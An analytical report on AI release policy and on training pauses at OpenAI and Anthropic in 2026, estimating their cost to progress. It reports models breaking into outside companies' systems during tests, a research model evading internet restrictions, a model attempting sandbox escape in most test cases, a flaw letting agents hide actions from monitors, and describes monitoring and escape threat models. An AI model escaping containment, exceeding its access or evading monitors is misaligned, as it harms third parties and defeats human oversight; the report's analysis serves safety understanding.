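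The author takes seriously the objection that people could misuse a model to develop biological weapons or attack computers. Delaying the first dangerous models probably reduces that risk in the short term, but the author finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because defenders also learn from early releases what to expect. The answer may depend on the danger. Defence against biological weapons is probably harder than defence against cyberattacks, but a developer can have its model refuse biological requests without hindering many defenders. Keeping public models far behind internal ones might even be best, so that defenders always have a large advantage. However, this would cost the developer a lot of revenue, and society would be less prepared if the public models later caught up suddenly.

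Another objection is that a developer could use its best models internally and never release one capable of taking over. The author doubts this would work, because such a model might appear safe in tests, influence the decision about its own release, or escape. Competition would also make the company or government eager to use a model so much better than anything else.

The author thinks the biggest drawback of releasing models may be that it speeds up rivals' research, which would bring dangerous models sooner and shrink the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh this. That guess is important because withholding a model would slow most of the industry if rivals depend heavily on released models. Measurements of open-weight models are not yet good enough to decide the question. A release delay may also be a political first step towards delaying internal use,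 which the author accepts as a possible justification if supporters are open about it.

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act will have similar requirements from 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers to meet certain obligations before they offer models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the EU. The author worries that such rules delay releases while internal use continues, but is far from confident that they do more harm than good. SB 53 also requires large developers to report to the state on the risks of internal use, but this does not delay that use. Many open-weight models also fall below the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than either limit, so any delay from these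 rules would mainly affect the larger models of the leading companies.

For models that can automate most or all AI research, the author would have companies release a model to the public before using it for research, the reverse of the usual order. This would remove the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to the public, but it would also give rivals and criminals the model at the same time as its developer. The author adds that a model too dangerous to use inside or outside the company may be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to use it.

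## What happened when training was stopped

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of the training of its most capable models, and Anthropic stopped a smaller part of its own. Each stop interrupted the work that produces better models, but lasted only weeks and left some research running.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes several stops that followed.

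OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. The stop probably disrupted reinforcement learning too, because a model can't attempt most programming tasks properly without running code.

OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its newest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer, and meanwhile used smaller training runs and evaluations to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. The August post mentions no stop in pretraining.

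OpenAI's posts give no start date for either stop. The two-week pause came after the July incident and was over by 18 August. The largest run was still on hold that day, and OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. If this was the same run, the hold lasted at least 10 days and at most about eight weeks, counting from the beginning of July.

It isn't clear whether the run had already begun. In August OpenAI called the run "planned", but in September it wrote of restarting a run it had paused. On 1 September, OpenAI was also still holding back some smaller experimental runs, which may matter for later models.

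OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI's research compute cost about $14 million a day in 2024, based on Denain and Wu's estimate, so the investigation used roughly a day's worth of research compute or less. Most of the cost was therefore probably engineering time and delayed work.

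### GPT-6 Astra between the warning and the release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced its conclusion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with a pause on all internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

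| Date in 2026 | Training and research | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses Astra work that doesn't meet the new rules | OpenAI expands testing before any release |
| 18 August | Some Astra training and evaluation continues, but many workloads are still waiting | No date announced |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large RL run | No date announced |
| 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs are still on hold | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and considers its safeguards sufficient |
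| 3 September | | OpenAI begins the release |

The workloads still paused on 18 August had to move to more secure environments before they could resume. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work before the rest, so research aimed purely at making Astra more capable was probably delayed longest. Some Astra training already met the new rules and could continue.

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release". It did not say when it had originally planned to release the model, so the length of the delay is unknown. If Astra could otherwise have gone on sale on 7 August, the day of the warning, the public waited 27 days, during which the frontier would normally advance about 1 ECI point. The real wait was probably shorter, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time for testing anyway. But the two-week RL pause also affected some of Astra's training,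 and part of that pause may have come before the warning.

OpenAI used some of the delay to train Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to respect limits on what it was allowed to do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, and Astra never did. These results compare two models, so they don't show how much Astra improved during the delay.

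The long hold on larger RL runs probably had little effect on the Astra that customers received in September. OpenAI wrote that it had held these runs back for future versions of Astra, and it restarted the large one only six days before the release. If the hold delayed any model, it was more likely GPT-6.1 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The continuing cost of monitoring

After training resumed, OpenAI kept the monitoring it had expanded in the summer. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. These check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft and similar behaviour. If the system finds a likely serious breach, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

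This monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has also covered every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

The cost is less than 20% of all training compute. Pretraining involves hardly any inference, and in RL, part of the compute goes into adjusting the model after it has made its attempts. If s is the share of a developer's training compute that goes to monitored inference, the same training takes 1 + 0.2s times as much compute as before. With a fixed stock of chips and the usual fivefold yearly growth in training compute, the developer falls behind by

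ln(1 + 0.2s) / ln 5 years

| Share of training compute that OpenAI monitors | Extra compute | Setback in compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 11 days |
| 50% | 10% | 22 days |
| 100% | 20% | 41 days |

OpenAI has not published the share, so these are only examples. The setback happens once and doesn't grow as long as the 20% stays the same. It also affects only compute, which is one source of progress. By the rough estimate in the section on statistical studies, growth in training compute adds about 6 to 8 ECI points a year, so a 22-day setback would lose OpenAI about 0.4 points. That is close to what OpenAI could have lost in the two-week pause. The monitoring may therefore slow OpenAI as much as the pause did, although it could need less compute as engineers improve it.

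### The September halt

On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), a Hungarian news report, an employee noticed the alarm within three minutes. The system was supposed to stop the run automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it by hand, and did so two and a half hours later. Even with the new monitoring, OpenAI could not be sure of stopping a run quickly.

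*OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Origo describes the halt more narrowly, as covering tests and development in which models can use outside tools. Pretraining involves no such tools, so it could have continued under Origo's account. OpenAI's later announcement fits that account better, since it mentions resuming RL and internal inference but not pretraining. In either case, the halt covered evaluations as well as training, so it also interrupted work that the summer's two-week RL pause had not.

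OpenAI will not restart the run in which the incident happened. It planned a new run with further safety changes instead, so it lost the training it had already done as well as the time spent halted. OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run had lasted, but if it had been going for 30 days, a replacement begun after an 11-day halt would reach the same point 41 days late. The run was training an internal research model, which may never have been meant for release.

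News reports disagree on the date of the incident. Singh's Reuters brief of 23 October, based on OpenAI's post *Securing our frontier model training environment* from the same day, put it on 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the post as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the date Origo had already reported from OpenAI's own account. If the incident had happened on 2 September, OpenAI would have waited 18 days before pausing training. The brief probably left the zero off "20".

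During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and used them to move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and barred internet access for frontier training. The ban may create lasting extra work, because engineers have to build offline copies of whatever websites and services a training task needs.

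OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 47 days after RL resumed. That is long enough for substantial new training, but OpenAI also had to test the model and add safeguards in that time.

### Anthropic's pause and its releases in September

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and that most had since resumed. It had also moved engineers to security work.

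An RL environment is a set of tasks and the software in which a model attempts them. A developer can remove some environments and continue training on the others, so its chips can stay in use. The model then gets less practice in the skills those environments teach, such as attacking or defending computer systems. Moving engineers to security work could slow research more broadly. Anthropic did not say how many engineers it moved or how many environments it paused, so the effect is even harder to estimate than OpenAI's.

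Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's halt began, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by the end of the month. Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on these models before the halt, so they aren't evidence that it gained from the halt. OpenAI had also released a new flagship less than three weeks earlier. The releases do show that Anthropic could still finish new models soon after pausing part of its RL. Any advantage Anthropic gained from OpenAI's halt would show in the models the two companies finished later in the autumn.

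In late September, customers choosing between the two companies saw two new Claude models released while OpenAI cancelled its next Astra. OpenAI may have lost some business, but the cancelled release would explain any loss better than the training halt, because customers couldn't notice the halt in the products they already used.

### How much progress the pauses could have cost

At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, the progress lost in a pause is

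loss = 14 × days / 365 × share of progress stopped × share not recovered

If everything had stopped and OpenAI had never made up the time, it would have lost about 0.5 points from the two-week pause and about 0.4 from the 11-day halt. The table shows the combined loss under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Loss in ECI points |
|---|---|
| All progress stopped, nothing recovered | 1.0 |
| Half of progress stopped, nothing recovered | 0.5 |
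| Half of progress stopped, 94% of the lost time recovered | 0.03 |
| All progress stopped, and work returned gradually over the four weeks after each stop | 2.0 |

The 94% comes from Lifland's simulation of a six-week postponement of pretraining at Anthropic, so it may not apply to a stop in RL. The figure of one half is only an example. The ECI has risen much faster since developers began training reasoning models, so RL has probably contributed much of the recent progress. A stop in RL could therefore remove more than half of normal progress while it lasts.

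The last row accounts for queues. Suppose every workload stops for two weeks, and the workloads then return evenly over the next four. Each is idle for between two and six weeks, and the average is four, twice the official length of the pause. OpenAI's summer pause was partly like this, since many Astra workloads were still waiting on 18 August. However, engineers would restart the most valuable work first if they could, and idle chips could do other research in the meantime. In August OpenAI gave safety work priority, which may have been right but did less to limit the loss of capability.

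A loss of about 1 point is plausible if RL was as important as it seems and OpenAI recovered little. A loss near zero is also plausible, because neither stop changed OpenAI's orders for chips and buildings, and researchers could continue to develop methods. The monitoring would increase the loss by up to about 0.9 points if OpenAI had to monitor all its training compute, and by about 0.4 points if it monitored half.

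### Why the index can't settle it

Even a loss of 2 points would be hard to see in the ECI. For GPT-5.5, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval is 2.8 points below its estimate, which is as much as developers gain in 73 days at the usual rate. The score also changes only when Epoch AI adds a new model, so a stop between two releases doesn't appear separately in the index.

Another problem is that the frontier trend follows the best model from any company. If OpenAI loses a month while Anthropic continues at full speed, the best available score may not change. It could even rise faster than usual if Anthropic releases a model that month. A researcher would have to examine OpenAI's models separately, and there are too few of them to measure a delay of two or three weeks.

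GPT-6.2 Astra came out 17 to 47 days after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If each day of the September halt delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by a day, the halt accounts for 11 of those days, or 23% to 65% of the wait. The halt overlapped with the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the additional safety work, and OpenAI published no schedule for GPT-6.2 Astra that would let anyone separate the three causes.

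### Whether the pauses were more than publicity

OpenAI benefits from looking careful, and almost everything known about its pauses comes from its own statements. It announced the two-week pause only once it was over, and began selling GPT-6 Astra 16 days later. A company could also describe a delay caused by faulty software or a chip shortage as a safety measure. OpenAI's explanations of the summer pause differ somewhat. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, but wrote on 1 September that it had paused training after that incident to strengthen its infrastructure. Both can be true if it had already planned some of the safeguards.

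On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. The review supports OpenAI's claim that its systems needed work, but it doesn't show how much research OpenAI gave up to do that work.

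Abandoning a training run is also an expensive way to get publicity, unless the run is small. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge how expensive this one was without knowing its size.

### Records that would show a real delay

OpenAI could measure how much the pauses delayed particular runs by comparing their planned and actual dates, if it had recorded the plans beforehand. Weekly records of chip use would help too. If chip use for RL fell during a pause and use for experiments rose by the same amount, OpenAI had moved chips to other work, but if total use fell, some chips stood idle. The records would also have to cover the weeks after each pause, when many workloads were still on hold.

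Chip use doesn't measure capability, so OpenAI would also have to test its best internal model regularly on a fixed set of tasks. At 14 points a year, the score should rise by about 0.27 points a week. A two-week stop would appear as a flat stretch, followed by growth at the old rate or, if OpenAI caught up, by faster growth until the score returned to its old path. The test would have to be precise to about a quarter of a point, far more precise than the ECI for a single model. With less precise tests, researchers would need results from many pauses or from a much longer one.

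OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep such records private. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Evaluators with that access could check the records and publish only the length of the delay.
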